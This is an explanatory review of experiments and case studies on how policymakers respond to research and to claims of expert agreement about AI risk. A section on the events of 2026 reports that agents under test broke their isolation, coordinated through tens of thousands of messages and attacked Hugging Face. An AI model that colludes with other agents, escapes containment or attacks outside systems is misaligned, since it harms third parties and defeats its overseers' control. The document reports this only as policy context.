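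Two studies moved officials' support for rent control in opposite directions. Bergan's team raised it by more than a point with research in favour of the policy, while Lee lowered it with economists' finding that rent control doesn't increase affordable housing. Both messages used real research, which can find that a policy helps some tenants without adding to the supply of affordable homes. Officials who saw only one account moved in the direction it supported, which makes it harder to treat these studies as proof that evidence leads officials to the right answer. Someone who chooses which true findings to put in a briefing therefore has some influence over officials' positions, as in the two accounts of loss of control.

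A much larger study found that local government workers paid little attention to the quality of evidence. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) surveyed 1,713 of them in November 2025 using a conjoint experiment. Each participant saw four tables comparing two hypothetical programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and chose which programme, if any, to recommend. The tables listed 15 features of each programme, such as its results, cost, sample size and political support, which varied at random.

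| Change in one feature of a programme | Effect on the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (not significant) |

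Participants gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment, although focus groups can't reliably measure effects. They also rated programmes with large effects as better studied, even though the researchers had assigned effect size and study quality independently. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

Participants' recommendations also depended on how the result was worded. In the eviction scenario, they advised a fictional city with an eviction rate of 6%, and the standard deviation between cities of its size was 3 percentage points. A drop to 4.5% could therefore be described as a fall of half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points, or 25%. Participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than in standard deviations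 or percentage points.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether the quality of evidence matters, but their participants made different kinds of judgements. Bergan's officials read about one policy at a time, with evidence that was clearly either a body of research or an anecdote. Spohn's participants weighed a line about methods against 14 other features in a table. A policymaker might notice weak evidence when it is the main thing they are reading about, but overlook it when they also have a budget and a city council to consider. If this applies to AI, a short briefing that gives a large estimate of harm may be persuasive even when the estimate has little evidence behind it.

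### Why the results differ

The results of Lee's survey and Baekgaard and colleagues' Danish experiments are compatible, though they are often cited on opposite sides of the debate over whether politicians listen to evidence. They are compatible because Lee measured which policy officials supported, while the Danish experiments measured whether politicians read a table correctly. A councillor can read the table correctly and still prefer public schools for other reasons, and an official can accept economists' conclusion about rent control without being able to interpret the data behind it.

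The Danish task left more room for motivated reasoning than Lee's did. The Danish politicians had to interpret the evidence themselves, and at each step they could stop early if they liked the answer. Lee's officials read a one-line conclusion from experts who had already interpreted the evidence. To resist it, they had to doubt the experts or decide that the conclusion didn't settle the policy.

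The issues also differed. About a quarter of the Danish politicians expressed the strongest possible support for public provision, and the experimenters chose the subject because it provokes emotion. US officials may care less about GMO foods, on which the parties were only 0.6 points apart in Lee's control group. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Danish politicians' attitudes also distorted their answers about road maintenance, which is less politicised than schools.

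A briefing on AI could resemble either study. An official could misread a table of test results for several AI models, with different numbers of trials, in the same ways as the Danish tables. A sentence such as "evaluators concluded that safety tests miss some dangerous behaviour" would be harder to misread, but it would depend on the official trusting the evaluators. That may be a problem if officials view AI scientists as unfavourably as the public does.

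### Who answers these surveys

Officials who dislike research probably ignore emails from researchers, so the participants in a study may not be typical of all officials. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only makes the groups within the study comparable.

Nonresponse is the worst in the largest study. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 local government employees and heard from 0.7%, although they had to predict the addresses, so many of the emails may never have arrived. If the 28-point effect of a large result existed only among the people who answered, the average effect across everyone on the list would be 0.2 points. That is implausible, but the data can't exclude it. Of the participants, 71.5% were Democrats. Only 2.5%, or about 43 people, were elected officials, so the study is better evidence about the staff who write recommendations than about the politicians who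 vote on them.

The Danish survey had a much higher response rate, at 39%. The largest gap in correct answers in its school and road experiments was 51 points. Even if attitudes had no effect on the councillors who didn't respond, that gap would still average about 20 points across all the councillors surveyed.

Lee's participants came from places that were larger, more educated and less favourable to Donald Trump than average. Lee reweighted the control group's answers to correct for this, and the changes in their positions stayed almost the same. But the weights were based on characteristics of the places, such as population and vote share, so they couldn't correct for any greater interest in research among the officials who took part.

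### From survey answers to official acts

An official who moves half a point on an anonymous survey might not vote differently, especially if the vote comes months after the briefing. But a staff member or lobbyist might have more influence than a survey message that takes a few seconds to read, because they can return with more detail and answer objections.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research about pending proposals. In an interview about this work, the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators in a Southern state on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. Because the briefings came through colleagues, legislators may have trusted them more than briefings from an unknown academic.

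Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues from two field experiments that legislators also influence each other, so changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. Surveys of isolated officials miss this influence, and it makes experiments inside a legislature harder to interpret. Suppose a briefing raises support for a bill by 10 percentage points among the legislators who receive it, and by 4 points among unbriefed colleagues who follow them. Comparing the two groups would put the briefing's effect at 6 points, which is too low because the briefing also raised support among the unbriefed colleagues.

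Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, whose directly elected mayors have considerable power over local policy. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they updated their beliefs when they learned them. In a separate experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send them. This is the clearest evidence that research can change what governments do. But reminder letters are cheap and raise revenue, so few people have a reason to oppose them, whereas an AI law that imposes costs on companies would face organised opposition.

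Information can also change how legislators vote. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave half the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. However, the information was about public opinion, not expert opinion. The study suggests that a report of expert agreement on AI could influence a vote less than a poll of the legislator's district, but no experiment described here compared the two.

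### Agreement, or just a finding?

Lee's survey comes closest to testing a consensus message on officials. Its control group read nothing about experts, but both groups read that some people object to the policy. The result therefore suggests that an expert conclusion can change officials' positions on an issue they know is publicly disputed. It doesn't show how officials would react to learning that experts disagree.

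Spohn and colleagues varied whether other researchers had repeated a study and, if so, what they found. A repeat with the same result made no meaningful difference to officials' recommendations, and only a repeat that found a larger effect did. Officials may not value agreement between studies, or they may have overlooked one line among 15. Agreement between two studies is also much less than a consensus among experts.

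Repeating Lee's survey with a third group, who read that experts are divided, would test the missing comparison. That message would mislead officials about GMO safety, but for AI risk both messages can be accurate. The obstacle is recruiting enough officials, because detecting an effect as small as Guo and colleagues' estimate for disagreement would take about 2,200 people, more than three times as many as Lee surveyed.

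## How have policymakers responded to claims about AI risk?

US state legislators paid more attention to emails about AI when the emails contained facts or stories. More than 125 UK lawmakers have publicly backed a campaign to treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a security threat. Neither example shows whether claims about expert agreement influenced lawmakers. Both sides in disputes over AI law cite expert agreement and doubt, and how well these arguments work depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

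### Emails to state legislators

The largest experiment on officials and AI is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, the researchers and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar on AI. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random.

The messages took three approaches. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral information with fact sheets. The control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each approach had one version about economic and technological competition and another about social and ethical effects.

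The researchers recorded whether anyone in an office clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control messages, expert information increased engagement by 28%, and stories increased it by 34%. In a later summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff put the increase for stories at 30%. The ethical theme worked as well as the economic one.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices engaged with the control messages. If 10% did, expert information would have raised engagement to 12.8% and stories to 13.4%. With groups of equal size, the 0.6-point difference between the two approaches would have a standard error of about 1 point. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.7 points, which is nearly as large as the entire 2.8-point effect of expert information, so the result doesn't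 rule out a moderate advantage for either approach.

The "expert information" in the emails consisted of facts about AI, and the emails did not vary how many experts agreed with a claim. Staff might also have clicked because their legislator opposed regulation and wanted to know what its supporters were planning. The experiment measured attention, which may not change anyone's position.

The design could still test the missing comparison. Half the offices could receive an email stressing how many AI researchers see a serious risk, and the other half an email stressing how much researchers disagree. Both emails would give the same percentages. With 7,300 offices and engagement near 10%, such a study could detect a difference of about 2 percentage points. It would also avoid nonresponse, the worst problem of surveys, because the researchers would observe every office, including those that ignored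 the email.

Legislatures engaged more if they had more staff and resources, or if their state had less experience with AI policy. The second pattern may be less common now, because the experiment took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and few officials are still new to the subject.

### Support for regulation before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. If both samples were random, this increase is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

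But the surveys can't show what caused the change. ChatGPT made AI familiar to officials just as news coverage and expert warnings multiplied. Officials who worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer the second survey. "Regulating AI" also covers very different policies. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 690 local officials, approval varied widely between uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery.

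Many state legislators favoured early action on AI even before ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey that followed the email experiment, in late 2021 and early 2022, in which 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Later warnings therefore can't fully explain legislators' interest in regulation. Only 129 offices answered, about 2% of those invited, so the share among all legislators could be quite different.

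Support fell as the questions became more specific. Almost everyone (96%) supported careful management of AI, but only 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus" on mild measures, which some legislators may support as a first step and others as a way to avoid stronger rules. An experiment that measured only general support for regulation could miss this difference.

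The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. On the ethical and social effects of AI, both Democrats and Republicans ranked academics and think tanks second on average. Legislators therefore seem willing to hear from experts, although this is based on what they told a researcher.

### Doubt and agreement at state hearings

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI bills became law. In one case, doubt about a risk changed the form of regulation but didn't prevent it. In 2019, Idaho legislators debated a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not.

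One state bill originally required that software used in bail decisions be proven free of bias. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers objected that such bias was "a theoretical potential problem", whereas the existing bail system was already unfair to poor defendants. The bill's sponsor responded by stressing transparency instead. Legislators removed the requirement but kept the public's right to inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously.

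The unanimous vote doesn't show that supporters had persuaded anyone that the risk was real, because a legislator who doubted that the software was biased could still vote to let people check. The debate shows that warnings about AI can serve commercial interests. The head of a trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill, and software that led courts to release more defendants without bail threatened those companies' business.

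Experts appeared to agree on a 2022 Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and law enforcement. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and it passed with some Republican votes. A year earlier, a Colorado bill on the use of AI in insurance passed on party lines after hearings with no academic witnesses.

The academics may not have made the difference, because the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill regulated private companies, and ten insurance associations opposed it or sought major changes. The facial recognition bill restricted public agencies, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from a young company with little history of lobbying. The six supporters were also chosen as witnesses, so their support isn't a measure of what experts in general think.

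### Public statements and common knowledge

Public statements are the most prominent attempts to show that experts agree about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories included AI experts and public figures, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement expresses agreement about a priority without specifying how likely extinction is. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%, so it is compatible with the wide disagreement in expert surveys.

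A list of names also doesn't show what share of experts agree. Five hundred signatures would be much stronger evidence of agreement if the organisers had asked 1,000 representative researchers than if they had asked 10,000. An official can't tell whether the people who didn't sign disagreed, disliked the wording or never received an invitation. A list is therefore weaker evidence than a good survey, although signing in public may show more commitment than answering an anonymous question.

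Such a list may also affect officials without changing what they believe about AI. The Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge of how many people take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People who privately worry about extinction may stay silent because they expect others to find the idea ridiculous.

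Suppose ten legislators all privately think AI could cause extinction. The first will say so regardless of the others, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Eventually all ten speak. But if the second legislator waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first ever speaks, even though everyone's beliefs about AI are the same. A public statement that made the second legislator willing to speak after one colleague could then change nine public positions.

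The statement changes only what the legislators expect of one another, so a survey of their beliefs about AI risk before and after it would find no change. The gateway belief model and the Bayesian account would not explain the statement's effect, because they cover how people change their minds about a claim.

### Briefings in the UK

The campaign group ControlAI began briefing UK parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked each to support a public statement about the extinction risk from superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 126 of its first 140 briefings were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone.

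ControlAI's campaign had better early results than its staff had been told to expect. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of the lawmakers she and her colleagues met between late 2024 and May 2025 publicly supported the campaign, acknowledging concern about extinction and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and over 110 UK supporters, and credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign had more than 125 supporters by July 2026.

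Signing means taking a public position, so it is a much more meaningful outcome than a click. But ControlAI had no control group, and lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may already have been unusually concerned. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, though she found that approaching others also worked. Some supporters signed after constituents emailed them, so the total doesn't measure the briefings' success rate. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number of these supporters at only five to ten, from over 10,000 emails.

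Even if the briefings changed lawmakers' positions, the reason would be unclear. The lawmakers heard about the danger, warnings from people who develop advanced AI, and the need to discuss the problem openly. They were also given a clear request, and later lawmakers could join a list that already had colleagues' names on it. Any of these could have mattered more than a belief that experts agree.

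ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by randomly choosing which of the lawmakers who accept a meeting are briefed first. Comparing how many lawmakers in each group have signed before the second group is briefed would show how many sign because of the briefing.

A study would have to brief every lawmaker to isolate the effect of a consensus claim, and randomise whether they hear that most experts see a serious risk or that experts are divided. If 33% signed after the first message and 23% after the second, the study would need about 630 lawmakers to detect the difference with 80% power. With 200, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 18 points or more.

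### Who gains from doubt?

Tobacco companies could delay regulation by creating doubt about the harms of smoking, without having to prove it was safe. By 2018, some people were warning that doubt about superintelligence could become politicized in the same way, because regulation would threaten the profits of some of the world's largest companies.

The argument applies even if sceptics are sincere. Many AI researchers doubted talk of superintelligence because exaggerated promises had damaged their field before. Governments cut funding in the 1970s after early predictions failed, and another slump followed in the 1980s. Opponents of regulation could quote these researchers without paying them or misrepresenting their views.

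Doubt about the risks of AI could last longer than doubt about the risks of tobacco, for three reasons. Many of the people who understand AI best build it for a living, so they have an interest in avoiding restrictions. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe. Some AI companies also run the social networks and search engines where people learn about the issue.

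But in 2018 there was little sign of an organised campaign to play down AI risks. A survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risks. AI companies can also benefit from emphasising danger, if seeming responsible helps them avoid stricter laws.

An official who suspects a company's motives still has to decide what its statements show about the risk. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A company that wants to avoid regulation would have a 90% chance of calling the danger speculative if it were speculative, and an 80% chance if it were real. By Bayes' rule, this statement should lower the official's estimate only to 28%. If the company would have a 20% chance of issuing a warning when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't, a warning should raise the estimate to 46%.

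This reasoning fails if warnings also serve the company, perhaps by advertising how powerful its product is. In either case, a self-interested motive does not make the statement false. An official who rejected every argument that served the speaker's interests would have rejected the Idaho bail insurers' argument for transparency, which may have been right.

### How much evidence should a law require?

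Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high can delay regulation and lead governments to neglect some risks. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so officials who want proof of danger before requiring companies to disclose that information may never get the proof.

Policymakers also learn little from a few years without a disaster when disasters are rare. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a technology is harmless or that it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. Even if it is dangerous, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. Ten such years should therefore lower the official's belief that the technology is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. If officials wait for a disaster to settle the question, any law they then pass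 will be too late to prevent it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, instead puts the burden of proof on those who say superintelligence can be developed safely. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The table compares this scientific condition with the opposite rule.

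| What experts think | Restrict only if experts agree it is dangerous | Ban until experts agree it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| They agree it is dangerous | Restrict | Ban |
| They disagree | Do not restrict | Ban |
| They agree it is safe | Do not restrict | Lift the ban, if the public supports it |

The two rules lead to different policies only when experts disagree, as they do now. The accurate statement that "experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe" therefore supports inaction under one rule and a ban under the other. An experiment on officials would need to measure which rule they start from, because the statement could push two groups of officials in opposite directions and still have an average effect close to zero.

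Companies that want to avoid regulation also have a reason to prolong disagreement under the first rule, as do supporters of the ban under the second. If "broad consensus" meant 90% agreement, slightly more than a tenth of experts could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Defenders of the ban could reply that this is reasonable when the possible harm is extinction, while opponents could point to the diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured in the meantime.

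Supporters of evidence-led policy want governments to respond to disagreement by producing better evidence. They recommend that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require them to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also want evidence on what AI adds to a risk beyond what someone could already do with a search engine.

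A government can also agree in advance on what it will do if certain evidence appears. For example, a law could require extra safeguards for any model that an approved test shows can significantly help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators who disagree about when, or whether, a model will do this can still vote for the law, because those who think it will never happen expect the law to have little effect.

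This approach needs someone to judge the evidence, but AI has no established equivalent of the bodies that do this in medicine or climate science. One proposal is for an international scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, that would report where experts agree and disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already does some of this. In it, Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence to be robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and much thinner for risks that depend on future capabilities.

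A panel would help only if officials trusted it. It would need members independent of AI companies, but many of the people who know the leading systems best work for those companies. Excluding them would make the panel less informed, but if they were included, suspicious officials would have a reason to ignore its conclusions.

### Is the agreement overstated?

Some sceptics are concerned that campaigners exaggerate how many experts worry about speculative dangers. Only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risks when asked an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI. The sceptics think politicians and the media have given extinction far more attention than most researchers do, and that the public may feel excluded from decisions about more ordinary uses of AI.

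The 3% figure is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, because it is happening now or seems more certain.

The sceptics' argument is stronger when it concerns priorities, because a legislature has limited time and whatever it spends on extinction leaves less for biased software or fraud. The defence lawyers in Idaho made a similar point when they contrasted a theoretical harm with an existing one. But some measures address both kinds of risk. For instance, requiring companies to report serious incidents could reveal ordinary failures as well as early signs of a loss of control.

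### The events of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Before the attack, officials had mostly had to rely on forecasts and laboratory studies to judge whether AI systems might escape their developers' control.

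Campaigners soon tested the Hugging Face attack as a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants continuously record how they feel about what they hear. The consultancy concluded that a persuasive case for safeguards starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the attack, and ends with the possibility of catastrophe.

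None of the participants took part as policymakers, and the published summary doesn't compare this story with a statement of expert agreement. After an incident, officials may depend less on experts for some questions, such as whether an attack occurred, but they would still need experts to judge whether it makes a catastrophe more likely.

The official response was mixed. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Axios, 2026). By mid-September, President Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, yet on the same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according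 to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

The order of events does not support the conclusion that the attack persuaded officials to act, or that expert warnings failed to persuade Trump. Hawley had co-sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act before the attack, so his inquiry may reflect a position he already held. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

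Trump's position is hard to classify. It did not change if only support for binding rules counts, but it moved towards the experts who had called for caution if any safety measure counts. He might have signed the accord because he had become more concerned, because the companies wanted it, or because a voluntary agreement made it easier to refuse a law.

Too many other things happened in those weeks. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and paused some of its training, and the head of Anthropic argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Suppose the share of senators who support mandatory testing rose from 40% to 55% between June and October. We couldn't tell from that rise alone whether the attack accounted for all 15 points, whether it accounted for 5 and the warnings added 10, or whether the warnings worked only because the attack had made them believable.

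Comparing senators who did and didn't attend an expert briefing wouldn't solve the problem, because those who were already worried would be more likely to attend. A researcher could still randomly assign legislative staff to receive different accounts of expert opinion now. This would measure the effect of a consensus message on people who have probably heard about the attack. That effect could be larger or smaller than it would have been on the same people in June.

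## Does perceived contentiousness weaken the effect of evidence?

Telling people that politics has distorted a science can cancel the effect of a consensus message about it. The main experiment on this, which tested how the US public responded to messages about climate change, found this only among people who knew relatively little about politics and science. None of the studies described here tested whether people who see AI risk as more contentious respond less to evidence about it. Some compared Democrats with Republicans, but party doesn't measure perceived contentiousness, because members of the same party can disagree about how disputed AI is.

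### Disputes among experts, parties and the public

A legislator could see AI risk as contentious because experts disagree about it, because the parties do, or because the public is angry about it. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, experts may disagree about a technical question that few voters have heard of, and parties may disagree about a vaccine that nearly all doctors consider safe.

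Disagreement among experts makes evidence seem less reliable. Political conflict can do the same if officials suspect that someone chose the evidence to suit a cause. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety problem is real. The official also thinks an honest study would have an 80% chance of reporting the problem if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, such a report should raise the official's estimate to 63%. But if the official thinks there is a 50% chance that campaigners picked the study, and that they could have found one like it whether or not the problem was real, the same report should raise the estimate only to 39%.

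Conflict between parties can also make it politically risky for officials to change position. An official who accepts the evidence might say so in a survey but still vote with the party. Party conflict encourages motivated reasoning too, because it gives officials a side to defend. The Danish councillors, for instance, misread data about public and private schools but showed no such bias when the schools were labelled only "A" and "B".

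Public controversy could weaken or strengthen the effect of evidence, because it makes some votes riskier but also gives officials a reason to read a briefing. Suppose a briefing raises support by 4 points among officials who read it, and controversy cuts that to 3 points but increases the share who read it from 30% to 50%. The average effect across all officials rises from 1.2 points to 1.5. Survey experiments don't measure this increase in readership because they show the evidence to every participant.

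Consensus messages may also have more effect on people who see an issue as disputed, since they work best on those who underestimate how much experts agree. But an accurate message about the chance of an AI catastrophe would often confirm that experts disagree.

### Adding politics to a consensus message

Bolsen and Druckman (2016), in *Partisan Group Identity and Belief in Human-Caused Climate Change*, randomly assigned 1,329 Americans to five groups:

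- The control group read no message.
- The consensus group read that a report by 300 expert scientists had found climate change to be mainly due to human activities. The message added that the report's reviewers included the National Academy of Sciences and agencies with oil company representatives.
- The politicization group read the same statement after a passage saying that politics nearly always colours scientific work and that advocates use evidence selectively. The passage added that some people therefore consider the human role too uncertain to judge.
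- The warning group read a rebuttal first, saying that there was virtually no uncertainty and that scientists agreed. They then read the politicizing passage and the consensus statement.
- The correction group read the rebuttal last.

Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much humans cause climate change. Bolsen and Druckman expected reactions to depend on knowledge as well as party, because people who follow politics are more likely to know their party's position and defend it. They therefore divided participants by their scores on 11 factual questions about politics, science and energy. The table shows how much each group's average rating differed from the control group's.

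| Participants | Consensus statement | With politicizing passage | With passage and warning | With passage and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable Democrats | +0.47 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Less knowledgeable Republicans | +0.52 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| More knowledgeable Democrats | +0.35 | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.21 |
| More knowledgeable Republicans | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.40 |

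Among less knowledgeable people in both parties, the consensus statement raised belief by about half a point, and the politicizing passage cancelled that gain. Comparing the two messages directly gives stronger evidence of this than the published tests, which compare each message with the control group. The passage lowered belief by about 0.6 points among the Democrats in this group and 0.9 among the Republicans. Each drop is more than two and a half times its standard error, as estimated from the published ones.

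Neither the warning nor the correction restored the gain. Warnings had worked in Bolsen and Druckman's earlier experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes, and corrections had helped slightly with nanotubes. According to slides from a Society for Risk Analysis webinar (SRA, 2018), corrections can work especially well when people are motivated to be accurate. People may be easier to protect from politicization when they haven't heard years of political argument about the subject. If so, a warning might have worked better for AI in 2021 than it would now.

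The evidence for a backfire among more knowledgeable Republicans is weak. Bolsen and Druckman used one-tailed tests, which detect only movement in the predicted direction, and treated p-values of up to about 0.10 as marginally significant. A conventional two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the result could easily be due to chance. These Republicans also lost confidence in the scientific community, by 0.33 points on a three-point scale. That drop is significant in a two-tailed test, but it is one of dozens of comparisons, most with only 30 to 60 people in each group. The gain among less knowledgeable Republicans is fragile too, since it lost significance when the researchers moved the knowledge cut-off by one question.

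The consensus statement had no detectable effect on support for climate policy in any of the four groups, even where it changed beliefs. An official who wanted to block a climate bill may therefore have had little to gain from politicizing the statement.

### Weaker evidence or a competing message?

These results don't establish that perceived dispute weakens the consensus statement's effect, because no group read the politicizing passage without the statement. If the passage alone would have lowered belief among less knowledgeable Democrats by 0.62 points, the observed total of −0.15 would mean that the statement still added its usual 0.47.

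If the passage alone would have had no effect, on the other hand, it must have stopped the consensus statement from working. Someone writing a briefing can make up for the controversy with more evidence if the messages compete, but if controversy stops people from using evidence, adding more won't help until the writer deals with their suspicion.

Bolsen and Druckman measured perceived politicization by asking participants how much political considerations affect the information the public receives about climate change. But they asked this after participants had read the messages, so the messages could have changed their answers. They also didn't test whether the messages' effect depended on perceived politicization.

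Still, people who saw more politicization did not always resist the evidence. More knowledgeable Democrats saw more politicization than less knowledgeable ones (5.62 against 4.83 on a seven-point scale), yet the consensus statement raised their belief even when it came with the politicizing passage. Bolsen and Druckman suggest that these Democrats already knew about the political argument and had taken it into account. The evidence also supported their party's position, which probably helped.

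### Party opinion and party messengers

In a 2026 experiment, about 1,630 Americans guessed what share of one group (scientists, their own party or the other party) supported expanding nuclear power, saw the actual figure and guessed again. The figure for scientists was 65%, far below the 97% in the climate message, which makes nuclear power more like AI than climate change is.

Participants who saw the scientists' figure revised their guesses upwards by about 9 points more than the others. The effect was about 7 points smaller for the most conservative participants than for the most liberal. Conservatives may have trusted the figure less. They may also have started with higher guesses and had less to correct, since Republicans are more favourable to nuclear power than Democrats.

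Participants who saw their own party's figure lowered their guesses by about 7 points relative to other participants. This may just be accurate learning, although the researchers compared it to a backfire effect. Only 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear power in a 2022 Gallup poll, so a Democrat who guessed 50% and then saw the real figure should have lowered the guess.

More surprisingly, raising people's estimates of scientific support seemed to worsen their attitudes to nuclear power. The researchers measured attitudes only once, at the end. The people who raised their estimates most were probably those who had started with the lowest ones, and they may have disliked nuclear power all along. This could produce the result even if the message made everyone slightly more favourable. Every participant also saw some group's figure, so the experiment can't show whether any of the messages worked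 better than no message.

The experiment also tested whether "atomic energy" sounded better than "nuclear energy". The wording made no difference to attitudes, but people who read "atomic" trusted scientists less (5.12 against 5.43 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suspected that the unfamiliar term seemed like an attempt to mislead.

Who delivers a message may matter more than statistics on what a party's members think. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) found that attributing climate messages to Republican or military leaders can make them more effective. In another climate experiment, corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest. A Republican senator's warning about AI might therefore persuade Republican legislators more than the same warning from a scientist,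 even if the legislators see AI as a partisan issue.

### How contentious is AI?

Americans have a low opinion of AI scientists, but that opinion is less partisan than their views of climate scientists. Walter and colleagues found that ideology and media habits predicted people's views of climate science and of science in general much better than their views of AI science. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that opinions of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in daily life. Walter concludes there that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

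A briefing from AI scientists may thus face distrust in both parties, mainly because people believe that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found that the parties agreed on some AI questions but not others.

| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
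| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 26 points or more. The large gaps on policing and weapons are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the small ones don't prove that the parties agree. The table shows legislators' own opinions, but not whether they thought the other party disagreed.

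The four state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied suggest that how partisan AI becomes depends on which problem and remedy legislators are discussing. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

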